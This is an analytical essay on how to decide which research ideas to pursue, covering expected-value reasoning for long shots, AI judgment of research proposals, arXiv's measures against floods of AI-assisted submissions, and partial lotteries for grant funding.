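Accepting a hypothesis means treating it as established enough to rely on. A hypothesis is worth pursuing if it deserves further work, whether or not it is probably true. In 1984, a doctor had good reason not to give ulcer patients antibiotics, while a funder had good reason to pay for a trial of them, even if the two agreed about all the evidence.

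In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a research tradition from pursuing it. He thought scientists should accept the tradition that has been best at solving important problems, but may reasonably pursue one that has lately been making faster progress, even if it has solved less overall. So a scientist can accept one theory and work on its rival. Laudan's test is useful for a young program with some results, but an idea that nobody has worked on yet has no rate of progress to measure.

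Later accounts look beyond the track record. Daniel McKaughan (2008), in *From Ugly Duckling to Swan*, returned to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's account of abduction, which is reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. McKaughan reads abduction as advice about what to test next when money and time are short, whereas many readers have taken it as an argument that the hypothesis is probably true. On his reading, an improbable hypothesis can go first if testing it takes almost no money or time. Rune Nyrup (2015), in *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit*, similarly argues that a hypothesis that would explain a lot is worth pursuing because we would gain more if it were true, even though it isn't obviously more likely to be true.

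In 2012, Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber applied this distinction to continental drift. They argued that it was irrational to dismiss Wegener's theory as unworthy of pursuit, a weaker claim than saying geologists should have believed it. Will Fleisher (2022) calls reasons to work on a theory "inquisitive reasons" when they concern how the work would help inquiry. One such reason might be that hardly anyone else is working on the theory. A scientist can then honestly defend a theory energetically while giving it a 10% chance of being true.

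Jamie Shaw (2022), in *On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness*, doubts that anyone can justify even minimal criteria for which ideas are worth pursuing. Shaw draws on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who stressed that some theories have recovered after they seemed refuted. If so, an idea's present failings don't prove that it is hopeless. This seems a good argument against banning any line of research. But a funder with a hundred applications and money for ten must still reject ninety, and can at least state what its choice depends on.

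### When a long shot is worth testing

Suppose an idea has a 70% chance of being right, would be worth 10 units if it were, and costs 2 to test. Its expected net value is

0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5.

Another idea has only a 3% chance of being right, but would be worth 500 and costs 5 to test. Its expected net value is

0.03 × 500 − 5 = 10.

A laboratory with room for one test should choose the second idea, although it is almost certainly wrong.

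If an idea has probability p and value v, and testing it costs c, the test breaks even when pv = c, so the break-even probability is c/v. That is 20% for the first idea and 1% for the second. If AI makes the second test ten times cheaper, its break-even probability falls to 0.5/500, or 0.1%, and similar ideas with probabilities between 0.1% and 1% become worth testing.

The break-even probability falls less if the laboratory can't run every test whose expected return exceeds its cost. With 10 units to spend and plenty of ideas of both kinds, it could test five likely ideas for a net gain of 25, or two long shots for a net gain of 20. Each test now displaces another. If the displaced work would have returned 3 units for every unit spent, spending 5 units on a long shot means giving up 15, which raises its break-even probability back to 3%. Laboratories may often face this limit. In a survey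 of over 600 scientists by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (*AI in Science*, 2026), respondents reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. In such fields, AI has probably sped up the production of ideas more than the testing of them.

Failed tests can also be worth something. If a negative result is worth f, the expected net value is pv + (1 − p)f − c, and the break-even probability becomes (c − f)/(v − f). With f = 2, the long shot breaks even at about 0.6% instead of 1%. If f is as large as c, the test is worth running at any probability, but this doesn't justify testing everything, because people usually learn very little from a negative result that everyone expected. A failure is worth most when it rules out something people were relying on or produces data that others can use, and somebody has to publish it for others to benefit.

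The calculation also assumes that the test gives the right answer. Suppose it detects 80% of true ideas but also passes 5% of false ones. Among 1,000 ideas with a 3% chance each, about 24 true ones and 49 false ones would pass, so an idea that passes has only a 33% chance of being right. That is enough to justify a second test, but not to accept the idea. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise the chance to 89%. At a starting probability of 0.1%, two passes would raise it only to about 20%. A laboratory that tests thousands of unlikely ideas and publishes whatever passes once will mostly publish false results.

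The value estimates are the weakest part of this calculation. If the long shot is worth 150 instead of 500, testing it loses 0.5 on average. Doubling v has the same effect on the result as doubling p. People can check their probabilities against a record of which ideas turned out to be right, but nobody finds out what a failed idea would have been worth. The people proposing an idea also often estimate its value, and a high enough estimate will justify testing any idea. At a value of 5 million, the same test breaks even if the idea has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

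### When AI ranks ideas by probability

An AI system that ranks hypotheses by how likely they are to be true will always put one with a 70% chance above one with a 3% chance. If a laboratory tests only the top of the list, it has stopped distinguishing between which ideas to pursue and which to accept, perhaps without anyone having decided to. The system will also look very successful, because its choices will be right 70% of the time. A rival system that chose unlikely ideas would be right 3% of the time, even if its choices were twice as valuable.

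Scoring ideas for "promise" may not help, because a 6 out of 10 could describe either a likely but dull idea or an unlikely but important one. A model trained on past confirmations would favor safe ideas, since those are the ones that get confirmed.

Predicting what researchers will do next has a similar problem. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and scored more than 90,000 proposals by how closely they matched what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This is a reasonable test of whether AI shares researchers' taste, but training models to maximize this score would harm minority research programs, because a proposal that nobody else would have made scores low however good it is.

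### How well AI judges promise

A better-designed system could estimate value and cost as well as probability, but it would need good judgment about which research is worth doing. The TASTE benchmark by Baig and colleagues, from August 2026, tests this judgment for AI safety research. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored them again. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about.

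The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60% agreement, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. The test had only 92 pairs, so a score within about ten points of 50% could be luck. Even Fable 5 therefore did barely better than guessing, and none of the other frontier models tested did clearly better than chance.

The human figure of 77% comes from pairs that were selected to be clear-cut. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. They also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and a reader of Baig and colleagues' post objected that neither people nor models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. TASTE therefore gives a funder little reason to trust an AI's choice between two proposals, and not much more reason to trust a quick choice by a single expert.

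The reasons researchers disagree about a proposal are more useful than the scores they give it. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23% they disagreed about what was likely to work, and in another 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Each cause calls for a different response, but an overall score from 1 to 5 doesn't show which one applies.

The models judged each proposal by how well it answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though the test covered only 18 pairs. A funder who uses AI to compare proposals could try leaving the call for proposals out of the prompt.

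AI does far better once someone has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. They designed experiments one after another, and a separate AI agent coded the models' experiments. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human attempts with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the average cost per run. This fits the contrast Hall and Myers found in political science between designing studies and picking questions. For now, AI seems more useful for finding a cheap way to test an unlikely idea than for deciding whether the idea is important enough to test.

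### Who decides what is worth solving

Scientists already ask AI for that kind of help, though they usually have an idea or question in mind first. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to OpenAI's models. According to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, 68% of the scientists used the tools to explore or refine research ideas. Of the messages about ideas, about 23% asked AI to propose research questions, 36% asked it to improve an idea the scientist already had, and 35% contained a specific question.

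In this sample, scientists still supplied the idea about three times as often as they asked for one. But all of them had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and OpenAI employed or paid all three authors. Software classified the messages without anyone reading them. The counts also don't show which suggestions scientists adopted. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked for proposals when exploring research directions, and accepting one suggestion at that stage could shape years of work.

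The conflict is more open over problems that AI companies choose themselves. On September 11, 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced its solution to a Millennium Prize problem, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted the text as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medalists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they see solutions as a proxy for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught. A company that uses the problem as a benchmark can announce the answer and move on. The medalists call the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned" and warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground."

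In *Our new blog for science* (2026), OpenAI argues that speeding up discovery is one of the most effective ways to make advanced AI benefit everyone. It has also partly conceded the point about understanding. It describes its October manuscripts as "raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *AI-assisted science*. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends AI solutions more directly in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, so verified machine proofs add to their tools. And if enough computing power solves a famous problem, people have learned that it was easier than they thought. Famous problems also make convincing tests of a model, because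 so many able people have failed to solve them.

Mathematicians also disagree among themselves. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, explains in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as the means, while others mainly want understanding and see solving problems as the means. Gowers doesn't want to tell either group that its attitude is wrong. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) points out that mathematicians themselves singled out the Millennium problems and put prizes on them. M. Levent Doğan, whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's, adds that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers and can hardly complain that machines are good at it.

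Gans and Doğan are right about the incentives, but the medalists could accept that and still be right about what to do next. Funding solutions was a good way to get understanding when nobody could produce a solution without it. Now that AI can, a solution alone is worth less, and funders who value it as they did before will fund too many. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations," which would reward understanding directly.

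This is a dispute about v, so more accurate probabilities would not resolve it. Whoever owns the AI chooses v. Jeannot (2026) makes a similar point in *The Industrialization of Research* about the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within ten years. Jeannot argues that its priorities come from national security and industrial competitiveness rather than from the scientific community. That may be legitimate for a government program, but scientists with other aims then need another source of computing power.

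### A scoring form

A funder or laboratory can keep these disagreements visible by asking for four separate entries instead of a single rating for promise. The last column shows the form filled in for the long shot, with a range added for its value.

| Entry | What to write down | Who should fill it in | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | The chance that the idea is right | Several people and different AI models, separately | 3% |
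| Value | What would change if it were right, and for whom; what a failure would rule out | People outside the proposing team, including likely users | 150 to 800 |
| Cost | The price of the first test that could change a skeptic's mind, and the work it would displace | Whoever would run the test, with AI looking for a cheaper design | 5 |
| Neglect | Who else is working on the idea, and the chance that they will get the answer anyway | Someone who has searched the old literature as well as the new | 10% |

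Neglect matters because a project adds little if others would soon have found the same thing. If q is the chance that they would, a rough estimate of the project's net value is pv(1 − q) − c. This ignores the benefits of an earlier answer or a second confirmation. If q is 80% for the 70% idea because many groups are already working on it, its net value falls from 5 to −0.6. The long shot, with its original value of 500 and a q of 10%, still has a net value of 8.5.

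Allowing for neglect, the long shot breaks even at a probability of 0.7% if it is worth 800, and at 3.7% if it is worth 150. Its estimated probability of 3% lies between the two, so the decision depends on the idea's value, and asking another model whether the idea is true is unlikely to settle it. A funder could go ahead with an idea whose probability is above the break-even point at both ends of the value range, and decline one that is below it at both. For ideas in between that reviewers can't rank reliably, the funder might draw lots, but it may be easier to look for a cheaper test first. If an AI system could design a test that cost 2 instead of 5, the long shot would break even at 1.5% even with the lowest value, and the laboratory could run the test without settling what the idea is worth.

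## Separating productive dissent from crankery as submissions multiply

Filling in a form like this one takes several people's time, so a funder can do it for a hundred ideas but not for a hundred thousand. Someone first has to decide which ideas deserve a careful reading. That used to be fairly quick, because people could usually recognize bad work by how it looked.

A productive dissenter gives other researchers something they can check or answer, even if it turns out to be wrong, while a crank holds on to a claim regardless of the evidence against it. Both reject what most of the field accepts, and both are usually wrong, so a moderator can't tell them apart by asking who is right.

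### The flood

arXiv is the main server for preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives its totals: 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. arXiv capped submissions on October 1, but October still set a record of 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

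The recent growth in submissions probably comes from AI agents. Contaldi (2026) found in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* that the number of papers outside computer science grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025, with no visible effect from chatbots. From December 2025 the number was 17% above that trend, soon after companies released models that could work alone for long stretches. Mathematics papers rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, while experimental particle physics showed no similar jump. The effect was largest in fields where one person can finish a paper at a desk, and single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70%. An AI agent did the analysis and first draft for Contaldi's own paper in under four hours, work that Contaldi thinks would normally have taken at least a week.

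These counts don't measure quality, and some of the extra papers are surely good. The evidence from journals is more discouraging. Submissions to *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT appeared, mostly because of manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, which editors were much more likely to reject without review (Lawford, 2026, *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*). Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* reports 780 submissions, 55% more than the year before. Editors rejected 87% of them without review. The engineering preprint server engrXiv turned away about half of what it received after an influx of papers that were coherent enough to pass a casual glance (engrXiv, 2025, *wrap of 2025*).

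### New rules, and whom they burden

arXiv tightened its rules four times in a year. Since October 31, 2025, it has taken review articles and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference has accepted them, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced. Since January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, where an academic email address used to be enough. In May arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output. And since October 1, 2026, nobody may submit more than two papers a month, including any that moderators reject.

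The suspensions do the least harm to dissent, because they depend on whether anyone read the paper before submitting it, not on what it claims. Typical evidence is a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, or a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. The Next Web reports that one in 277 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. But the rule only catches careless people. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that detection tools have a short useful life, because AI improves and users react to each new measure.

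The rule on position papers is the worst for dissent. An argument that a field uses the wrong method or asks the wrong question is often a position paper, and its author must now persuade the field's reviewers before arXiv will post it. The endorsement rule creates a similar problem for outsiders. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, defends it as a way to reduce fraudulent submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026). An endorser doesn't have to agree with the paper, but someone whose theory the field rejects still needs a member of the field to vouch for them. One independent researcher's *Open Letter* (2026) describes asking arXiv for an accommodation and being told that it could not make exceptions.

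It is less clear whom the monthly cap affects. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth in mathematics to more authors, and estimates that the cap could have affected at most 23.5% of September's mathematics papers. They could both be right, because Contaldi counted papers that arXiv had posted, while moderators also spend time on those they reject. Either way, the cap hardly affects someone with a single theory, whether that theory is merely unpopular or worthless.

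In *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap burdens honest researchers, while paper mills can evade it by rotating submitters. Counting rejected papers toward the cap also gives authors a reason to hold back anything a moderator might dislike. arXiv lists "thin papers of narrow scope" among its problems, a description that fits many null results, which are already scarce. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap.

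### Quotas and fees

Journals have used caps and fees to limit submissions. *The Accounting Review* allows each author eight new submissions in 24 months, and *California Management Review* began charging fees in September 2026 after its caps proved insufficient.

Lawford compares the two in a simple model. An author has M manuscripts, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and may submit K of them. If authors can rank their own work, the average value of what they submit is

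1 − (K + 1)/(2(M + 1)).

Suppose paper quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each author may submit only their best two papers. An author with four manuscripts then submits papers averaging 0.70, and one with ten submits papers averaging 0.86. Without a quota, the average would be 0.5. There is some evidence that authors can rank their own papers, even if they overestimate the chances of acceptance. At one computer science conference, authors typically gave their papers a 70% chance when about 25% got in, but at another, authors' rankings predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

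But citations mostly go to work the field already likes. An author with two slots may well submit the papers most likely to succeed and hold back the unconventional ones. The quota would then raise average quality as the field measures it, but reduce dissent.

A fee lets someone with five strong papers submit all five, but it also favors people with money. In Lawford's model, if everyone has eight manuscripts and half the authors are twice as sensitive to fees as the rest, a fee high enough to cut the load to two papers per author stops the more sensitive half from submitting anything. Researchers without an institution to pay for them would probably be in that half, so a journal that charges fees needs to make waivers easy to get.

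### What a filter can achieve

Suppose 10,000 manuscripts arrive and 10 of them deserve an expert's careful reading. A filter that keeps 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones passes 9 good papers and about 500 bad ones, so fewer than 2% of the papers it passes are good. If submissions rise to 100,000 and there are still only 10 good ones, the same filter passes 9 good papers and about 5,000 bad ones, so under 0.2% are good.

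Even if AI increased the number of both good and bad papers tenfold, readers would have ten times as much to get through. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) argues that if researchers produce k times as many plausible manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays fixed, each manuscript gets about 1/k as much checking.

A second filter helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Passing each filter multiplies the odds that a paper is good by 0.90/0.05, or 18. The odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 18 to 999 after one filter and 324 to 999 after two, a probability of about 24%.

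| Filters | 10,000 submissions | 100,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| One | 509 pass, 1.8% good | 5,009 pass, 0.2% good |
| Two, independent | 33 pass, 24% good | 258 pass, 3% good |
| Two, with shared mistakes | 270 pass, 3% good | 2,633 pass, 0.3% good |

In the last row, half of the bad papers that get past the first filter get past the second for the same reason, and the rest have an independent 5% chance of passing. This removes most of the benefit. Two filters built on one AI model are likely to behave like this even with different instructions, because they learned from the same data, so a specious argument that gets past one will probably get past the other. Using another company's model for the second filter may not be enough either, since models from different companies can be about as alike as models from the same one.

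The 5% figure will also rise if authors can run the filter themselves. They can ask the same model for comments and revise until it approves. If each revision has an independent 5% chance of passing, a bad paper has a 64% chance of passing within 20 revisions.

A filter that keeps 90% of good papers can still lose half of the valuable dissent. Suppose eight of ten good papers are conventional and two come from minority programs. A filter that passes all eight but only one of the two still keeps 90%. A server should therefore separately measure how its filter treats papers with unpopular conclusions.

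### Criteria for crankery

In 1992 the mathematical physicist John Baez drew up a half-joking "crackpot index." It gives 5 points for each word in capital letters, 40 for comparing yourself to Galileo, and 50 for claiming a revolutionary theory without any concrete, testable predictions. Much of the index scores style, which was a decent guide for decades. A language model can now remove the capital letters and the comparison to Galileo in seconds, though checking for testable predictions still works. Singh (2025), in *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance*, observes that presentation is no longer the signal it was, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes the same problem for editors who sort papers by how well they read.

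Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. Larry Laudan replied in 1983 that people who think the Earth is flat make testable claims, though false ones, and that no single criterion separates science from everything else. Paul Thagard had suggested in 1978 that a theory is pseudoscientific if it makes less progress than its rivals for years and its supporters do little about its problems. Such supporters are close to what people mean by cranks, but a moderator with only one manuscript doesn't have years of their behavior to judge.

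Laudan seems right that no test works for everything, but a preprint server only needs a test that works for deciding which submissions to read. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* argues that AI tools for evaluating science should likewise be judged by how reliable they are for a specific purpose. A tool that is good at finding fake references may be useless for ranking theories, but a busy editor could easily use it for both.

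The table compares six criteria by what they would have done to the minority programs described earlier.

| Criterion | Successful programs at risk | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Continental drift, from a meteorologist; perhaps ulcers, from a trainee and a pathologist | Duesberg on HIV; cold fusion |
| Fit with accepted theory | Continental drift; bacteria as the cause of ulcers | Routine work that repeats the field's mistakes |
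| Answers to known objections | Continental drift, which lacked a workable force | Duesberg, who argued at length |
| Risky predictions | Wegener's version of drift, with its wrong speed for Greenland | Bold predictions that nobody can test for decades |
| Data, code or materials that others can check | Perhaps ulcers, while the bacteria would not grow | Sound data with a bad interpretation |
| Machine-checked proof | Every program above, if required outside mathematics | A valid proof of something trivial, or of something other than the paper's headline claim |

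Credentials and fit with accepted theory are the easiest filters to apply and do the most damage to productive dissent. But fit is also strong evidence of whether a claim is true, and a server that ignored it would be overwhelmed with papers on perpetual-motion machines. A reasonable compromise is to require more from authors whose claims fit poorly, without refusing to read their papers. For example, an author who contradicts a well-tested law could be required to describe an inexpensive test that a skeptic could run. Cold fusion made a prediction that could be tested this way, and other laboratories mostly discredited it within weeks.

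An author can paste any criticism into a chatbot and get a fluent reply, so answers to objections are less informative than they used to be. Reviewers can learn more from what the author has changed or withdrawn in response.

Avasthi would rely mainly on provenance, meaning raw data, code, instrument records and version histories. Honest researchers already have these, and faking them in bulk is harder. Checking provenance seems better than looking for suspicious text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a demonstration in which three differently worded manuscripts took about two hours each to generate and stayed below the warning thresholds of similarity checks. But a theoretical paper produces fewer records than an experiment, and agents will get better at faking them, so a server would sometimes have to rerun an analysis itself.

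### Outsiders with a checkable result

AI can also help outsiders do good work, and some of that work is easy to check. Suppose an amateur uses a chatbot to decipher an old coded letter. Anyone can test the proposed key without asking about the amateur's credentials, because a wrong key to a long cipher produces gibberish. The test is weaker for a very short cipher, which may have several readable solutions.

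The physics blogger behind 4gravitons wrote about AI tackling a publishable physics problem, then heard from readers who believed they had done something more impressive with it. The blogger replied with a post titled *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* (4gravitons, 2026). That is a sensible starting assumption for a new theory of physics, which a stranger can't check in an afternoon, but it would be a bad one for the deciphered letter. A server could therefore waive endorsement for any result that comes with a quick and decisive check, such as a decryption key, a counterexample or a formal proof whose statement a person has read.

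### A staged procedure

A server or journal could combine these tools as follows, with the cheapest checks first. Each step invites some kind of failure.

1. **Let software check facts.** Do the cited papers exist, does the code run, and do the statistics follow from the data? Return failures with the reason and let authors fix them. Authors will revise until they pass, which is harmless here, because a paper with corrected references is a better paper. The danger is that readers take a pass as a sign of quality.
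2. **Ask for one page on the dispute.** The author names the accepted claim that is wrong, the best objection to the paper, and a result that would make them give up. A chatbot can write this page too, so post it with the paper and consult it when the same author submits again.
3. **Ration submissions.** A quota is fairer to outsiders than a fee. Return the slot if the paper reaches a human reader, so that a serious but unpopular paper costs its author nothing. Groups can evade the limit by rotating submitters, but charging every co-author in full would discourage collaboration.
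4. **Run two differently built filters.** Hide authors' names from both, and test them on the same old submissions to see how often they make the same mistakes. Even then, both may reject an idea because the literature they learned from rejects it.
5. **Reserve reading time for rejected papers.** In the example with 10,000 submissions, two independent filters disagree about 951 papers, of which about 2 are good, and both reject some 9,016, which contain a good one only about one time in ten. Most of the random sample should come from the disagreements, with some from the rest in case the filters share a prejudice. Reading 100 of the disagreements gives about a one-in-six chance of finding a good paper, so managers will be tempted to cancel the sample. It becomes more useful if someone mixes in 50 unpublished papers that experts consider sound, half with unpopular conclusions, and counts how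 many of each half the filters reject.
6. **Give the survivors to people.** One interested reader should be enough to move a paper forward, since a majority vote would bring back the test of fit with accepted theory. Readers may favor their friends or their own pet theories, so rotate them.
7. **Allow one appeal.** The author must point to a specific mistake, and a person or model that had no part in the rejection decides. An appeal to the model that rejected the paper would usually get the same answer. Persistent people will appeal most, whether or not they have a case, and AI makes persistence cheap. An appeal could therefore use up one of the author's slots, which the server returns if the appeal succeeds.

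## Funding high-risk and unpopular research

Unpopular research can require years of salaries, equipment and computing time, and a funder has to commit the money before there are any results. Most public funders rely on peer review. Several researchers score each proposal, a panel discusses the scores, and the agency funds the highest-ranked proposals until the money runs out. Panels can usually spot a hopeless proposal, but they also tend to turn down unconventional ones.

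### How panels lose unconventional proposals

Funding agencies typically average reviewers' scores, and novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ones. Suppose three reviewers score proposals from 1 to 9. A safe proposal gets three 7s. A stranger one gets two 9s and a 2, so it loses with an average of 6.7, although two of the three reviewers thought it was outstanding. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) offers this as one explanation for why funding agencies are so cautious.

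Panel discussion can make novel research even harder to fund. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes ten years of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, but after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score. About 21% of all proposals were funded. The European Research Council, whose founders wanted it to support risky work, was also less likely to fund applicants who had published highly novel papers. Junior applicants it rejected then did less novel research, perhaps to improve their chances next time.

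The largest study, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), examined more than 100,000 renewals of the standard grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It found that riskier grants were markedly less likely to be renewed on all four of its measures of risk. Some of those grants may have deserved to end, since a novel project is not necessarily a promising one. Franzoni and Veugelers accept that nobody yet knows whether funding more novel proposals would produce more breakthroughs.

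Reviewers' scores are also noisy. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian analysis that recalculated the results for 2,705 applications as if the agency had picked different reviewers. Of the 620 applications that had won grants, 59% would sometimes have lost. Only 9% of all applications won every time. This noise hurts unconventional proposals more, because someone with a mainstream idea can usually find another funder to try.

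AI may be making grant applications more alike. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) used word choice to estimate how much of each abstract AI had written, for proposals and awards at NIH and the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They then measured each abstract's distinctiveness, meaning how far it was from work the same agency had funded the year before. Abstracts with high AI involvement were less distinctive than those with low involvement, by about 5 percentile points among NSF awards and about 4 among NIH awards. The pattern held when they compared only abstracts by the same researcher. Having AI rewrite older abstracts without changing the science hardly affected their distinctiveness, so shared phrasing does not seem to be the cause.

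This doesn't show that AI made the ideas more conventional, because researchers might use AI more when they are writing a safe proposal. But the incentive is a concern, because in applications from two large universities, the same increase in AI involvement was associated with about a 4 percentage point higher chance of NIH funding. There was no such link at NSF.

### Drawing lots when reviewers can't decide

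In a partial lottery, reviewers assess the proposals first, and chance decides only among those that they can't rank reliably. A careful version works like this:

1. Reviewers score every proposal separately, against a minimum standard.
2. The funder estimates how far each proposal might move up or down the list with different reviewers. Proposals that would almost always win are clear winners, and those that would almost never win are clear rejections.
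3. The funder pays for the clear winners and sends reasons to the authors of the clear rejections.
4. It draws lots among the rest for the remaining grants, in front of a witness.
5. It tells all applicants which group they were in, and follows the lucky and unlucky ones for several years.

The microbiologists Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall made the best-known case for awarding grants partly by lottery in 2016. They argued that reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones but can't predict which of the strong ones will succeed, so luck already partly decides which proposals near the funding line win. Choosing among those proposals by an open draw at least prevents favoritism.

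The philosopher Shahar Avin has argued that lotteries also help unconventional work. He added a central funder to the landscape simulations described earlier and found that funding with some random allocation did significantly better than peer review on large landscapes, where much remained unexplored. Those models have not held up well in other respects, so his result is fairly weak support for lotteries.

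In a 2019 model, Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom found that when few proposals can win, the effort researchers put into writing them may use up as much value as the funded science produces. A lottery reduces the reward for polishing a proposal that is already good enough. Their paper *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) compares review of proposals with review of finished work. A reviewer who thinks a surprising result is unlikely will give little credit to a plan to look for it, but can be impressed by the result once it exists. This helps explain why researchers often propose low-risk science. A lottery weakens the pressure to do so but doesn't remove it, because reviewers still decide who gets into the draw.

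For example, a call might receive 100 applications for 20 grants. The panel finds 10 clear winners, close to the 9% in the Australian data, and 50 clear rejections. The other 40 go into a draw for the remaining 10 grants, so each has a 25% chance.

Suppose that 12 of the 100 proposals are unconventional, and that the panel puts six of them in the middle group and rejects the other six. If the panel ranked the middle group itself and placed those six near the bottom, none would get a grant. The draw funds 1.5 of them on average, with an 85% chance of funding at least one. A lottery stops a panel from acting on small differences in score, but it gives no preference to dissent. The six rejected proposals never enter the draw, and if the panel rejected all 12, the draw could fund none of them.

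### What the trials have found

New Zealand's Health Research Council was an early adopter of funding lotteries, using one in a scheme for unconventional health research. According to the Volkswagen Foundation, the scheme awarded only three to eleven grants a year by lottery. Wang reports that applicants favored random allocation by about two to one, which shows that researchers can accept a lottery but not that it funds better research.

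The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany ran a more informative trial. Its "Experiment!" program gave up to €120,000 for risky ideas, which a jury judged without knowing who had proposed them. As Knoke describes in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, from 2017 the jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round, and the foundation then drew the same number by lot from all the eligible proposals. About 60% of projects led to publications, whether they were chosen by the jury or by lot. Women's share of the grants rose from one in six to one in four, apparently because the draw helped early-career researchers, more of whom are women.

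The equal publication rates suggest that both routes fund work of similar ordinary quality. But the program supported only 183 projects in total, including those from before the lottery, and the share that publish something doesn't measure how many breakthroughs each route produces.

The British Academy has used a lottery since 2022 for grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that about 60% of applications pass the quality threshold and enter the draw. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%, and their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, so the lottery seems to have increased their share of awards mainly by changing who applied. In the latest round, the Academy made 244 awards, funding 19%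 of applicants. It has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years were too few to judge the research.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses chance more sparingly. It tried lotteries in a postdoctoral program from 2018 to 2020, then allowed them in all its programs, according to *‘Unbiased’ approach will be used if peer review and debates cannot separate* in Research Professional News. Officials draw lots only if the funding line falls within a group of proposals of the same quality. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical method for finding that group by estimating each proposal's rank and how uncertain the rank is. The SNSF planned to refine its wider review procedure after an evaluation, reported in its *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format*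 (2024).

The Swiss rule also answers an objection raised in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). When every proposal above a minimum standard enters one draw, as at the British Academy, a proposal can lose to a clearly worse one. Drawing only among proposals that reviewers can't separate avoids this, but it also gives unpopular proposals less of a chance.

### How much expertise a lottery wastes

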